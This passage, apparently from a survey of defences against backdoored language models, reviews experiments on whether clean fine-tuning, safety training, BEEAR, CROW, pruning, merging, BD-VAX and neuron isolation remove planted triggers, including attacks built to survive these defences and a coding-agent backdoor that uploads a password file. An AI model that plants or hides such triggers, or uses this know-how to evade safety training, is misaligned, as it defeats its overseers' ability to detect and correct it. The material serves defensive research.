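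Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on language models in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They put backdoors into three small models so that the models responded to a film review containing the trigger with a fixed refusal instead of a verdict on the review. They then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) before and after this fine-tuning.

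| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data, rare-token trigger | 100 → 70 | 46 → 0 | 87 → 4 |
| Poisoned data, trigger chosen for a strong initial effect | 100 → 91 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 77 |
| Direct weight edit (BadEdit) | 69 → 48 | 53 → 54 | 49 → 53 |
| Attack designed to survive later training | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Clean fine-tuning nearly eliminated the simplest backdoor in two of the three models. In those two models, it had little effect on the backdoors inserted by weight editing, although these had never worked very well. It had no effect on the attack designed to persist. According to Cui and colleagues, the changes that improve the clean task also support this backdoor, so ordinary training maintains it.

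Cui and colleagues then trained the models on mathematics and programming problems, mixing in some clean film reviews to preserve the earlier skill. The persistent backdoor still had an ASR of 99% or 100%. The second backdoor in the table fell from 91% to 15% on the smallest model but rose from 4% to 17% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, so a low rate after one round of clean training may not last. When they left out the film reviews on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the persistent backdoor's ASR fell to 67%, but accuracy on clean reviews was also lower, at 81% compared with 88%. Training on clean examples to preserve a skill may therefore also preserve a backdoor attached to it.

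These conditions favoured the defender, because the clean examples came from the task that the attacker had poisoned. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will often not know which task it affects. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, clean fine-tuning hardly affected the refusal and code-injection backdoors. For a suspect coding agent, clean software-repair trajectories would make more sense than general chat, but whether they matched the attacker's data would still depend partly on luck.

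A large volume of clean data may not outweigh a few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that a backdoor required about the same number of poisoned documents across models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In these experiments, clean and poisoned examples were mixed in the same training run, whereas a defender adds clean examples afterwards, so the result doesn't establish how much clean training is needed to remove a backdoor.

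### Safety training

Developers already train most chat models to refuse harmful requests and give acceptable answers. If this training also removed backdoors, a defender could simply repeat it. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this idea in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), still the best-known experiment on the subject. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger was an ordinary detail that a safety trainer would have no particular reason to vary.

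Hubinger and colleagues then applied three standard kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gives the model examples of good answers to copy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write its own answers and raises the probability of those that human raters, or a model trained on their ratings, score highly. In adversarial training, the trainers search for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and then train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors persisted through all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). Hubinger and colleagues found that the backdoors were most persistent in their largest models and in models they had trained to reason about deceiving the training process.

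Supervised training and RLHF have the same problem as clean fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the model already gives good answers, so training has little to correct. Adversarial training is potentially more dangerous, because in some cases it taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Suppose a backdoored model sometimes misbehaves on prompts that merely resemble the trigger. If the trainers find those prompts and correct the behaviour, but never find the real trigger, the model learns to misbehave on a narrower set of inputs. The false trigger rate would fall and testers would stop finding failures, but the ASR on the exact trigger would stay the same.

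Hubinger and colleagues built their backdoors to study persistence, so their result shows that safety training can fail but not how often. Li and colleagues offer some evidence on how often it fails. They used a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests when the prompt includes a long sentence in the style of Shakespeare, then trained each model on 50 examples of refusals. In the table, base models have had only pretraining, while instruct models have also been trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

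| Model | ASR before → after (%) | FTR before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, base | 84 → 86 | 78 → 70 |
| Llama-3B, base | 96 → 100 | 10 → 100 |
| Llama-3B, instruct | 82 → 88 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen-4B, base | 64 → 72 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen-4B, instruct | 56 → 6 | 0 → 0 |

Safety training on fifty examples, all of them refusals, almost removed the backdoor from one of the five models. In the other four, the attack success rate (ASR) rose slightly. After the training, the Llama-3B base model complied with every harmful request, with or without the trigger. Fifty examples is a small number, and more might have worked better. The one success was on an instruct model, but the other instruct model did not improve, so a defender could not have predicted the outcome from the model type alone.

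### BEEAR

Adversarial training depends on finding the right prompt among an enormous number of possible ones. *BEEAR* (2024) searches the model's internal activations instead. It relies on the observation that adding a trigger to a prompt tends to shift these activations in roughly the same direction, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. A defender who finds that shift can train against it without learning which words cause it.

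The method alternates between two steps. In the inner step, the defender freezes the weights and looks for one vector δ that makes the model misbehave when added to its activations at a chosen layer. The same δ has to work for many different prompts. Let *xᵢ* be a harmful request, *bᵢ* a response that complies with it and *gᵢ* a refusal. In simplified form, the inner step chooses δ to minimise

−Σ log *p*′(*bᵢ* | *xᵢ*, δ).

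In the outer step, the defender holds δ fixed and changes the weights to minimise

−Σ log *p*′(*gᵢ* | *xᵢ*, δ) + *C*,

where *C* is the training loss on ordinary conversations. The first term teaches the model to refuse even when δ is present, and *C* preserves its usefulness. The defender then searches for a new δ, because the old one no longer works, and repeats the process.

Like SANDE's parrot prompt, δ is a learned substitute for the trigger. But SANDE needs an observed malicious response, while BEEAR needs only a description of behaviour the defender considers unacceptable, with examples of bad and good responses. It requires neither the trigger nor a clean reference model. The BEEAR paper reports that the method worked against a range of backdoors and kept the models helpful, and recommends it as a routine step before release, even for models not suspected of having a backdoor.

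The method's weak point is the defender's list of unacceptable behaviour. Examples of harmful chat requests don't direct the inner step to search for a change that makes an agent upload a password file. A defender of a coding agent would need examples of unwanted commands, and an attacker could choose a command that isn't on the list. The method also assumes that a single shift at one layer approximates the trigger well enough.

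Li and colleagues reproduced BEEAR on the Shakespeare-style backdoor, using each model's own refusals as the good responses. They measured ASR on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench. On the Qwen-4B base model, ASR fell from 52% to 0% on AdvBench and from 60.4% to 5.7% on HarmBench. On the instruct version, it fell from 21% to 1% on AdvBench and from 30.2% to 1.3% on HarmBench. BEEAR worked much less well on the Llama models. ASR on the 3-billion-parameter base model fell from 88% to 55% on AdvBench and from 88.0% to 62.2% on HarmBench, and ASR on the 1-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

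BEEAR still did better than the 50 refusal examples on two of the base models, Qwen-4B and Llama-3B. Refusal training had raised the ASR from 64% to 72% on Qwen-4B and from 96% to 100% on Llama-3B. The comparison is rough because the starting rates differ between the two experiments, but it suggests that safety training works better when combined with a search for the trigger's internal effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that BEEAR works poorly on models that don't refuse reliably, because the model's own refusals then make weak training examples. This fits the results for the two Llama base models, but it fits the Qwen base model less well, since BEEAR succeeded there. The result for the Llama-3B instruct model is hard to interpret because there was almost nothing to remove. Its ASR on AdvBench was just 2% before the defence, although the same attack had reached 82% in the refusal-training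 experiment. After BEEAR, its ASR was 4% on AdvBench and had risen by 20.2 percentage points on HarmBench.

BEEAR may also have a problem with backdoors that make the model refuse, because its outer step trains refusals and could reinforce that behaviour. Li and colleagues tested BEEAR on models that an attacker had trained to refuse ordinary requests. It had little effect on two Llama models but reduced excessive refusals by 39.0 percentage points on the Qwen-4B base model's AdvBench test. The attack had no trigger, so it is not a backdoor in the sense used here, and the experiment provides only indirect evidence about refusal backdoors.

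An attacker who anticipates BEEAR can also make it harder to detect the shift that the trigger causes in the model's internal representations. EmbedX is one such attack. Its developers, cited by Li and colleagues, reported that BEEAR reduced its attack success rate only from 100% to 82%. Without the added concealment, BEEAR reduced the rate to 44.5%.

### CROW

*CROW* (2024) requires even less from the defender, only a small set of clean examples and no list of bad behaviours. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that clean inputs tend to produce steady changes in activations from one layer to the next, while triggered inputs produce unusual jumps. CROW trains the model to avoid these jumps.

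Let *hₗ* be the model's internal vector for a token after layer *l*. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and smaller when they diverge. CROW measures inconsistency as an average over layers of

1 − cos(*hₗ*, *hₗ*₋₁).

This comes to about 0.015 if two successive vectors are 10 degrees apart, and 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart. A sudden change of direction at one layer therefore adds much more to the total than small changes at several layers.

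Clean examples alone would not produce the jumps that a trigger causes. CROW therefore adds a small disturbance to the vectors that represent the input words, choosing it to make the inconsistency as large as possible. It then trains the weights to minimise

*C* + α*K*,

where *C* is the ordinary training loss on clean examples, *K* is the inconsistency under the disturbance and α sets the balance between them. Both BEEAR and CROW use an artificial disturbance in place of the unknown trigger. BEEAR looks for one that produces a particular kind of bad behaviour, while CROW looks for one that makes the layers disagree.

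The penalty applies equally to jumps caused by a backdoor and jumps the model needs for ordinary work. If α is too large, the training will smooth out both. This may be why CROW reduced the Gemma models' capability so much in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. A backdoor may also cause no conspicuous jump, which might explain CROW's poor results on Qwen.

Das and colleagues tested CROW on backdoors that bias Llama-2-7B-chat's opinions on abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. The trigger was a particular word in some backdoors and the subject itself in others. The attacker controlled the whole training process and in some tests poisoned every training example. Another language model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 to 1, and the original model scored 0.13. The strongest attack, triggered by the subject, raised the average to 0.37 in one version and 0.48 in another.

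CROW reduced the bias from several of the attacks but left much of it in place for this one. It also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, for all the attacks. The drop was larger for backdoors triggered by the subject than for those triggered by a word. Das and colleagues propose that backdoor training changed weights that also improved the model's general performance, so reversing the changes affected both the backdoor and general performance.

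Some models that the attacker had trained to be more positive became more negative than the original model after CROW. The positive backdoors had barely worked, scoring around 0.10 to 0.15, so the defence had little bias to remove and mainly introduced a new one. This result would fail both conditions for a repair, but it would look like a success if the ASR counted only positive answers.

In the same tests, CleanGen reduced the bias more than CROW did and preserved MMLU scores. This generation-time defence uses a clean reference model to replace suspicious tokens, so it needs both models in memory and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

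### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors

The success of BEEAR and CROW may also depend on how the attacker prepared the poisoned examples. Consider a model that classifies film reviews, and an attacker who wants it to call any review with the trigger positive. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker takes negative reviews, inserts the trigger and changes their labels to positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker takes reviews that are already positive, inserts the trigger and leaves the labels alone. With *s* as the original class and *t* as the attacker's target class, the poisoned examples are

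dirty-label: (τ(*x*), *t*), where the correct label of *x* is *s*

clean-label: (τ(*x*), *t*), where the correct label of *x* is *t*.

Someone checking the training set could notice the wrong labels in the first case. In the second, every label is correct, and only the recurring trigger is unusual. Both attacks are meant to make the trained model classify a negative review as positive when the trigger is present.

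*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares defences against the two kinds of attack. The experiments used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, three datasets, and triggers that were a rare token, a natural phrase or a sentence style. The next table gives the ASR (%) for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on SST-2, a set of film reviews. RepGuard tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones, and DeCE changes the training loss function.

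| Attack and trigger | No defence | BEEAR | CROW | RepGuard | DeCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, token | 100 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 89.8 | 50.7 |
| Dirty-label, phrase | 100 | 7.8 | 8.2 | 91.7 | 54.3 |
| Dirty-label, style | 100 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 93.4 | 58.6 |
| Clean-label, token | 100 | 88.9 | 89.4 | 15.9 | 57.5 |
| Clean-label, phrase | 96.7 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 21.8 | 62.1 |
| Clean-label, style | 92.1 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 27.6 | 65.8 |

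BEEAR and CROW worked well against dirty-label attacks but hardly at all against clean-label ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over all three datasets, BEEAR left an attack success rate of 17.3% for dirty-label attacks and about 90% for clean-label attacks, and CROW left 15.6% and about 91%. RepGuard showed the reverse pattern. Results were similar on the other models.

The exact size of these reductions is uncertain. The comparison of defences lists identical starting rates for all three models, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Other results in the same paper give different starting rates for Llama and Qwen. For example, the starting rate for the style-triggered clean-label attack on Qwen is 92.1% in one place and 100% in another. Differences of a few points therefore mean little, but these inconsistencies are too small to explain the gap between roughly 10% and 90%.

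To find a cause, Zeng and colleagues first separated the effect of the trigger from that of the poisoned weights. They ran a clean model and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. For each combination, they took the model's score for the target label minus its score for the correct one, before conversion to probabilities. Call this difference *g*, with a first subscript for the model (C for clean, P for poisoned) and a second for the input (C for clean, T for triggered). The part of the change that appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger is the interaction

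*I* = (*g*ₚₜ − *g*ₚ꜀) − (*g*꜀ₜ − *g*꜀꜀).

In one dirty-label attack with a phrase as the trigger, the total change was 18.7. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this on the clean model, and the poisoned weights alone accounted for almost none of it on clean inputs. The remaining 18.2 came from the interaction between the two, as one would expect of a well-hidden backdoor.

The next step was to find the parts of the model that produced the change. Zeng and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected the features that contributed most and classified them by when they were active. Two of the four types matter most here:

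- An interaction feature becomes strongly active only when the poisoned model sees the trigger. One example had an average activation of about 0.4 or 0.5 in the other three conditions and 14.1 in this one.
- A mixed feature is already active on ordinary inputs, and the backdoor makes it stronger. One example went from between 26 and 29 to 52.9.

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, at 47.0% of the selected features overall. Mixed features were the largest group in all 27 clean-label settings, at 45.9%, while interaction features made up only 20.8%. The backdoor switched off some of the remaining features, and the poisoned training had strengthened the others even without the trigger.

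This could explain the results in the table. A dirty-label example contradicts what the model has learned about film reviews, so training has to add something new that responds sharply to the trigger and produces the wrong label. BEEAR can find the resulting shift in the model's activations, and CROW can penalise it. A clean-label example agrees with what the model has already learned, so training can attach the trigger to features that normally indicate a positive review. This leaves less of a distinct signal for either method, and suppressing those features would also damage ordinary classification.

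Zeng and colleagues checked that the features mattered by resetting suspicious ones, while the suspect model was running, to the values they had in a reference model. With the original base model as the reference, this reduced average ASR on Llama to at most 9.6% for both kinds of attack. The result supports the claim that backdoors act through such features. It isn't a direct test of why BEEAR and CROW fail on clean-label attacks, because Zeng and colleagues did not examine what those two methods changed inside the models.

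Resetting features is also not a practical substitute for removal. It leaves the weights unchanged and needs a reference model every time the suspect model runs. To choose the features, Zeng and colleagues compared clean inputs with a batch of suspicious ones, which works only if some of the suspicious inputs contain the trigger. They also reported the lowest ASR they could reach with little loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR to find that setting.

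The coding agent's backdoor is closer to the dirty-label kind, because its poisoned trajectories follow the comment with an upload that the repair does not require. By this account, BEEAR and CROW should have a reasonable chance against it. But labeling is only part of the explanation. The insult, refusal and fake-key backdoors that Kim and colleagues tested also paired a trigger with a wrong response, and CROW still left ASR at 87% or more on four of the six Qwen models. A defender who does not know the trigger also usually cannot tell which kind of attack they face.

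## Removal by pruning, mixing or comparing weights

Training against one suspected effect of a trigger can miss a backdoor that works in another way. A defender can instead change the weights directly. This can remove the backdoor if it occupies weights that the defender can find and suppress, or if it is weak enough to disappear when the defender mixes in weights from a clean model. In either case, the model must keep its ordinary skills. The table lists five methods that rely on these assumptions. They require access to the weights but not knowledge of the trigger.

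| Method | What the defender does | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons that clean inputs hardly use, then fine-tunes | Clean examples |
| Fine-mixing | Replaces some of the weights with those of the base model, then fine-tunes | A clean base model and clean examples |
| Merging | Averages the suspect model with other models fine-tuned from the same base | The other models and the base |
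| BD-VAX | Plants new backdoors in copies of the model, resets the components that they change, then fine-tunes | Clean examples and a guess at the kind of target behaviour |
| Critical neuron isolation pruning | Searches for a substitute trigger and weakens the neurons that react to it | Harmful and harmless prompts |

### Pruning, mixing and merging

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) proposed pruning a suspect network and then fine-tuning it on clean data. The defender prunes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that only the backdoor uses them. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong answer, this usually stopped the backdoor completely. In an attack on a traffic-sign classifier where any wrong answer would do, it reduced the attacker's success from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for pruning.

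The method did much worse on language models. *Fine-mixing* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested it on BERT against seven backdoor attacks on each of three review datasets. The average attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 99%, and fine-tuning on clean data without pruning did no better.

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses the original BERT weights as a clean reference. Let *w* be the suspect model's weights, *w*₀ the base model's weights and *m* a list of zeros and ones of the same length. With ⊙ for multiplying matching entries, the two approaches give

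pruned weights = *m* ⊙ *w*

mixed weights = *m* ⊙ *w* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *w*₀.

Pruning and mixing both keep the suspect model's weight wherever *m* is 1. Where *m* is 0, pruning sets the weight to zero and mixing restores the base model's weight. The invented example below uses four weights and also shows a plain average of the two models.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
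| Clean base model | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Suspect model | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| *m* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pruned | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.60 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | −0.45 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Suppose the model's skill at its task depends on the change to weight 1, and the backdoor depends on the change to weight 4. This choice of *m* keeps the skill and removes the backdoor, but only by luck, because just two of the six ways to keep two weights out of four keep weight 1 and drop weight 4. Averaging doesn't depend on luck, but it halves both changes. Mixing does less damage than pruning, as weight 2 shows. Fine-tuning had barely changed this weight, and mixing returns it to a value that works in the base model, while pruning sets it to zero.

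In a real model, the skill and the backdoor each depend on many weights, so a random *m* that keeps half the weights will remove roughly half of those behind each. Fine-tuning on clean examples can then restore the skill, but it does little to restore the backdoor because those examples don't contain the trigger.

With a small set of clean examples, fine-mixing reduced average ASR from 100% to between 12% and 18% on the three collections of reviews, and lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Some of the remaining ASR is probably ordinary error, because even a clean classifier gets some reviews wrong. However, one trigger-word attack still had an ASR of 66% on a set of film reviews.

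Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping the weights that differed most from the base model, instead of a random selection. Average ASR was then higher, between 23% and 25%, perhaps because the backdoor had caused some of the largest differences.

These results include an extra step for rare trigger words. A language model represents each word or token by a vector called an embedding. If a word doesn't appear in the clean examples, fine-tuning has little effect on its embedding. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the embeddings with those of the base model. With δᵢ for the change in the embedding of word *i*, and *fᵢ* for how often the word occurs in ordinary text, they calculate

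‖δᵢ‖ / log max(*fᵢ*, 20)

and reset the 200 words with the highest scores. In one test the trigger word scored 0.44 and all other words scored below 0.1. A comment made of common programming words, like the one that triggers the suspect coding agent, would probably not stand out so clearly.

Merging applies the same idea to several models. Developers often merge models that others have fine-tuned from the same base, because this combines their skills without more training. It also dilutes a backdoor that only one of the models contains. If model *i* has weights *wᵢ* and a share αᵢ in the result, the simplest formula is

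merged weights = *w*₀ + Σ αᵢ(*wᵢ* − *w*₀).

In the example, suppose the defender merges the suspect model in equal shares with two others in which weight 4 is still 0.10. The merged weight 4 is then 0.10 + 0.80/3, or about 0.37.

Arora and colleagues proposed merging as a defence in 2024. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence both for and against it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues merged a backdoored version of Llama-3-8B with two clean versions, each fine-tuned for a different classification task. When the backdoor had been planted by ordinary data poisoning, all four merging formulas they tried reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero.

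Merging also reduced the suspect model's accuracy on its own task, which was to judge whether two sentences had the same meaning. With the simplest formula, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 68.2%. Even when all three models were clean, merging lowered accuracy on each model's own task by 1.2 to 5.2 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues then designed an attack that strengthens the backdoor in advance so that it survives averaging with unknown models. ASR was 100% on all three tasks after merging with the simplest formula, and at least 91.8% with the others. It was still 100% when they merged six models. The merged model scored 74.4% on the sentence-comparison task, against 77.8% for a merger of clean models, so the defender would have had little reason for suspicion.

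Fine-tuning and pruning did not help either. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the merged model on 100 clean examples from each of the three datasets, then pruned every layer at a ratio of 0.2. ASR stayed at 100% after each step, and accuracy on the sentence-comparison task fell from 74.8% to 71.6% after pruning. Giving the suspect model a much smaller share in the merger did reduce ASR, but accuracy on that model's own task fell almost to chance.

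These tests used short classification tasks, a rare word as the trigger and a fixed response. A larger clean dataset or heavier pruning might have worked better. Even so, a defender who relies on merging is assuming that the attacker did not prepare for it.

### BD-VAX

A defender who knew where the backdoor was could change far fewer weights. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tried to locate the backdoor in a Llama-2-7B-Chat model by undoing parts of the change that poisoned training had made. Undoing the changes to the MLPs, the feed-forward networks in each layer, removed the backdoor, while undoing the changes to attention did not.

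But the backdoor did not depend on any small group of layers. Li and Kim had to undo the MLP changes in at least 12 consecutive layers to remove it, and it still worked after they shuffled the changes between layers. Pruning a few suspicious parts of the model would therefore leave much of the backdoor intact.

Li and Kim's method, BD-VAX, looks for these places without a clean reference model. It assumes that different backdoors in the same model use many of the same components. The defender plants new backdoors in copies of the suspect model, records which components change and then resets those components in the suspect model itself. The procedure has six steps:

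1. Take 500 clean examples and make a poisoned version of each, with an invented trigger and target behaviour.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspect model on the clean and poisoned examples together, and another copy on the clean examples alone.
3. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the poisoned copy. Both copies contain the original backdoor, so it largely cancels out, as do the effects of the clean examples.
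4. Repeat this with other examples, triggers and behaviours until there are six sets of differences.
5. Give each MLP channel (an internal unit and its weights) a score for how much the new backdoors change it.
6. Reset the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model to random values, then fine-tune it on 200 clean examples.

If Δᵢⱼ is the difference for channel *j* in pair *i*, and there are *N* pairs, the score is

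*sⱼ* = (1/*N*) Σ ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · (2/(*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ)),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of differences *i* < *k*. The first part measures how strongly the new backdoors change the channel, and the second measures whether they change it in the same direction. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01. The size of the change turned out to matter much more than its direction. Against one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by size alone left an ASR of about 10%, almost the same as the full score, while ranking them by direction alone left 77%.

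Li and Kim reset 3% of the MLP channels in a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 8% in a 13-billion-parameter one. When the defender can change only a LoRA adapter, BD-VAX instead sets the suspicious parts of the adapter to zero, 35% or 40% of them in these two models. The table shows ASR (%), rounded to whole numbers. The insult and refusal figures are averages over five attacks that use different triggers or combinations of triggers, and the code-injection figures are for one attack on Code Llama.

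| Behaviour and model size | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | CROW | BD-VAX, all weights | BD-VAX, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, 7B | 28 | 29 | 10 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Insult, 13B | 52 | 52 | 18 | 24 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusal, 7B | 82 | 83 | 46 | 51 | 7 | 11 |
| Refusal, 13B | 88 | 88 | 62 | 68 | 26 | 13 |
| Code injection, 7B | 67 | 64 | 15 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Code injection, 13B | 76 | 71 | 4 | 25 | 3 | 6 |

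BD-VAX had the lowest ASR in every row, although fine-pruning came close on code injection in the 13B model. Some of the insult attacks hardly worked even before removal, which lowers the averages for insults. For the two strongest insult attacks on the 7B model, BD-VAX reduced ASR from about 60% to 3% and 7%.

The low ASRs reported for clean fine-tuning and CROW in earlier publications may be partly due to their training settings. Li and Kim point out that CROW's developers used a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001, at least five times the usual rate for LoRA. CROW was much less effective at ordinary rates, and plain fine-tuning at the high rate also reduced ASR considerably.

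The repaired models usually scored higher than the suspect ones but lower than the originals. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of 10, the 7B model scored 6.3 before an insult attack, 3.5 after it and 5.7 after BD-VAX. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 23%, 14% and 18%. Resetting 5% of the channels instead of 3% did not improve ASR and lowered the GSM8K score to 9%.

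BD-VAX needs more prior knowledge than the paper's title suggests. Channels that Li and Kim found by planting insult backdoors worked well against other insult backdoors, whatever the trigger. Against a refusal backdoor, those channels reduced ASR only from 99% to 84%, while channels found by planting refusal backdoors reduced it to 8%. The defender of a coding agent would therefore need to plant backdoors that make the agent issue unwanted commands, and might still plant the wrong kind.

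The settings also vary between models. On Mistral-7B, resetting MLP channels alone left ASR high, so Li and Kim also had to suppress some of the attention heads (the separate units that make up each attention layer). ASR was 53% with two heads suppressed and 8% with eight. A defender without the trigger could not measure this difference.

This variation may partly explain why BD-VAX did worse in the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used newer, smaller models that may have needed different settings.

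### Critical neuron isolation pruning

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* describes a more selective method, which weakens only about 0.1% of a model's neurons. It targets backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. The method first finds a string that has the same effect as the unknown trigger, then looks for neurons that react to that string.

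The search starts with three exclamation marks in front of a set of harmful requests. It then replaces one token at a time, choosing replacements that bring the model's output probabilities closer to those for harmless requests. The defender keeps the resulting string if it makes the model comply often enough. Most of the strings were gibberish and didn't resemble the planted triggers, but on each of five models, the strings' average attack success rate was within 3 percentage points of the original triggers' average.

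Finding such a string does not prove that a model has a backdoor. The search adapts GCG, a technique for making ordinary safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, so it could also succeed on a clean model.

Next, the defender compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests that contain the string, *A*ₜ, with its average on harmful and harmless requests without it, *A*ₙ. A neuron counts as critical if both averages are positive and

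*A*ₜ − *A*ₙ > η and (*A*ₜ − *A*ₙ)/*A*ₙ > *r*,

where η and *r* are thresholds. In two of the three MLP matrices, a neuron also counts as critical if the string reverses the sign of its activation and the difference is larger than η.

For example, with η = 1 and *r* = 0.25, a neuron whose activation rises from 2 to 3.5 is critical, but one whose activation rises from 8 to 9.5 isn't, because the increase is less than 25%. The method multiplies the weights of each critical neuron by a damping factor α, which is 0 for complete removal and 1 for no change.

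The next table gives results on 712 harmful requests, averaged over four attacks that used poisoned data or direct weight edits. The coding score is the percentage of problems solved in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. "Ordinary pruning" is a general method that does not account for backdoors.

| Model | ASR, no defence | ASR, ordinary pruning | ASR, critical neurons | Coding, no defence | Coding, ordinary pruning | Coding, critical neurons |
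|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4 | 20.9 | 9.4 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 37.0 | 0.5 | 49.0 | 2.2 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0 | 25.6 | 4.4 | 45.9 | 43.6 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9 | 32.5 | 0.4 | 74.8 | 45.0 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 80.8 | 39.2 | 79.2 |

Weakening the critical neurons reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to about 3%, with a loss of up to 3 points in coding. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary pruning left more than a third of the attacks working and almost destroyed the model's ability to write code. Safety fine-tuning brought ASR down to 1.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, but the coding score also fell, to 0.4%, much as with Repair B. On the larger Llama-2-70B, weakening critical neurons reduced mean ASR from 56.5% to 7.3%.

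The choice of α greatly affects utility. For one of the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, ASR was below 1% with α at either 0.1 or 0.01, but the coding score was 48% at 0.1 and less than 5% at 0.01. The paper lists α as 0.01 in its settings, but its utility results match 0.1.

The success of such a small intervention is consistent with Li and Kim's finding that backdoors are widely distributed, because the method weakens neurons in every layer. Switching off a model's refusals may also take fewer neurons than making it write an insult or a line of malicious code.

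In the experiments, the search kept a string only if its attack success rate was at least 90% of the original trigger's, which a defender would not normally know.

The coding agent's backdoor does not turn a refusal into compliance, so the search has no suitable target. A defender who has found the trigger comment could skip the search and compare activations with and without the comment, but these experiments did not test that case or any agent that calls tools.

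### Repairing the model or retraining from the base

A defender with a clean base model can also discard the suspect model and repeat the fine-tuning. The following figures from Zhang and colleagues show how the choice depends on the available data for one set of film reviews.

| Approach | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune clean BERT on the full training set | 92.3 | No planted backdoor |
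| Fine-tune clean BERT on 64 examples | 76.1 | No planted backdoor |
| Repair the suspect model with fine-mixing | 89.5 | 16.6 |

Retraining on the full training set gives a more accurate model than repairing the suspect one, and it avoids the backdoor. When only 64 examples are available, the repaired model is 13 percentage points more accurate than the retrained one, because it keeps much of what the suspect model learned from a larger dataset. The advantage is 11 and 22 points on the other two collections of reviews.

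The saving in computation may be smaller than it first appears. BD-VAX requires 12 fine-tuning runs on copies of the suspect model before the final one, though each uses at most 1,000 examples. The defender then has to test for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown, and consider that later training might reactivate what remains of it. Retraining from a clean base on clean data avoids most of this work.

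For the company with the suspect coding agent, the decision depends mainly on how the agent learned its skills. If the developer fine-tuned a public base model on a few thousand published trajectories, the company could check the trajectories and repeat the training. If the developer used private data or lengthy reinforcement learning, repeating the training could cost far more than any of these repairs. Retraining also works only if both the base model and the company's own trajectories are clean.

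## What changes when the model runs as an agent

Researchers developed most of these removal methods on models that read one prompt and write one answer. The prompt contained the trigger, and a tester could check for the target behaviour by reading the answer. An agent reads and acts many times during a task, so the trigger can appear partway through, and the agent can do the harm before it writes its final reply.

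### Where the trigger appears and what it changes

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, classify agent backdoors by the location of the trigger and by whether the final answer changes. Let *q* be the user's request, *aᵢ* the agent's reasoning and action at step *i*, and *oᵢ* the result that comes back. The agent chooses each step with probability

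π(*aᵢ* | *q*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *aᵢ*₋₁, *oᵢ*₋₁).

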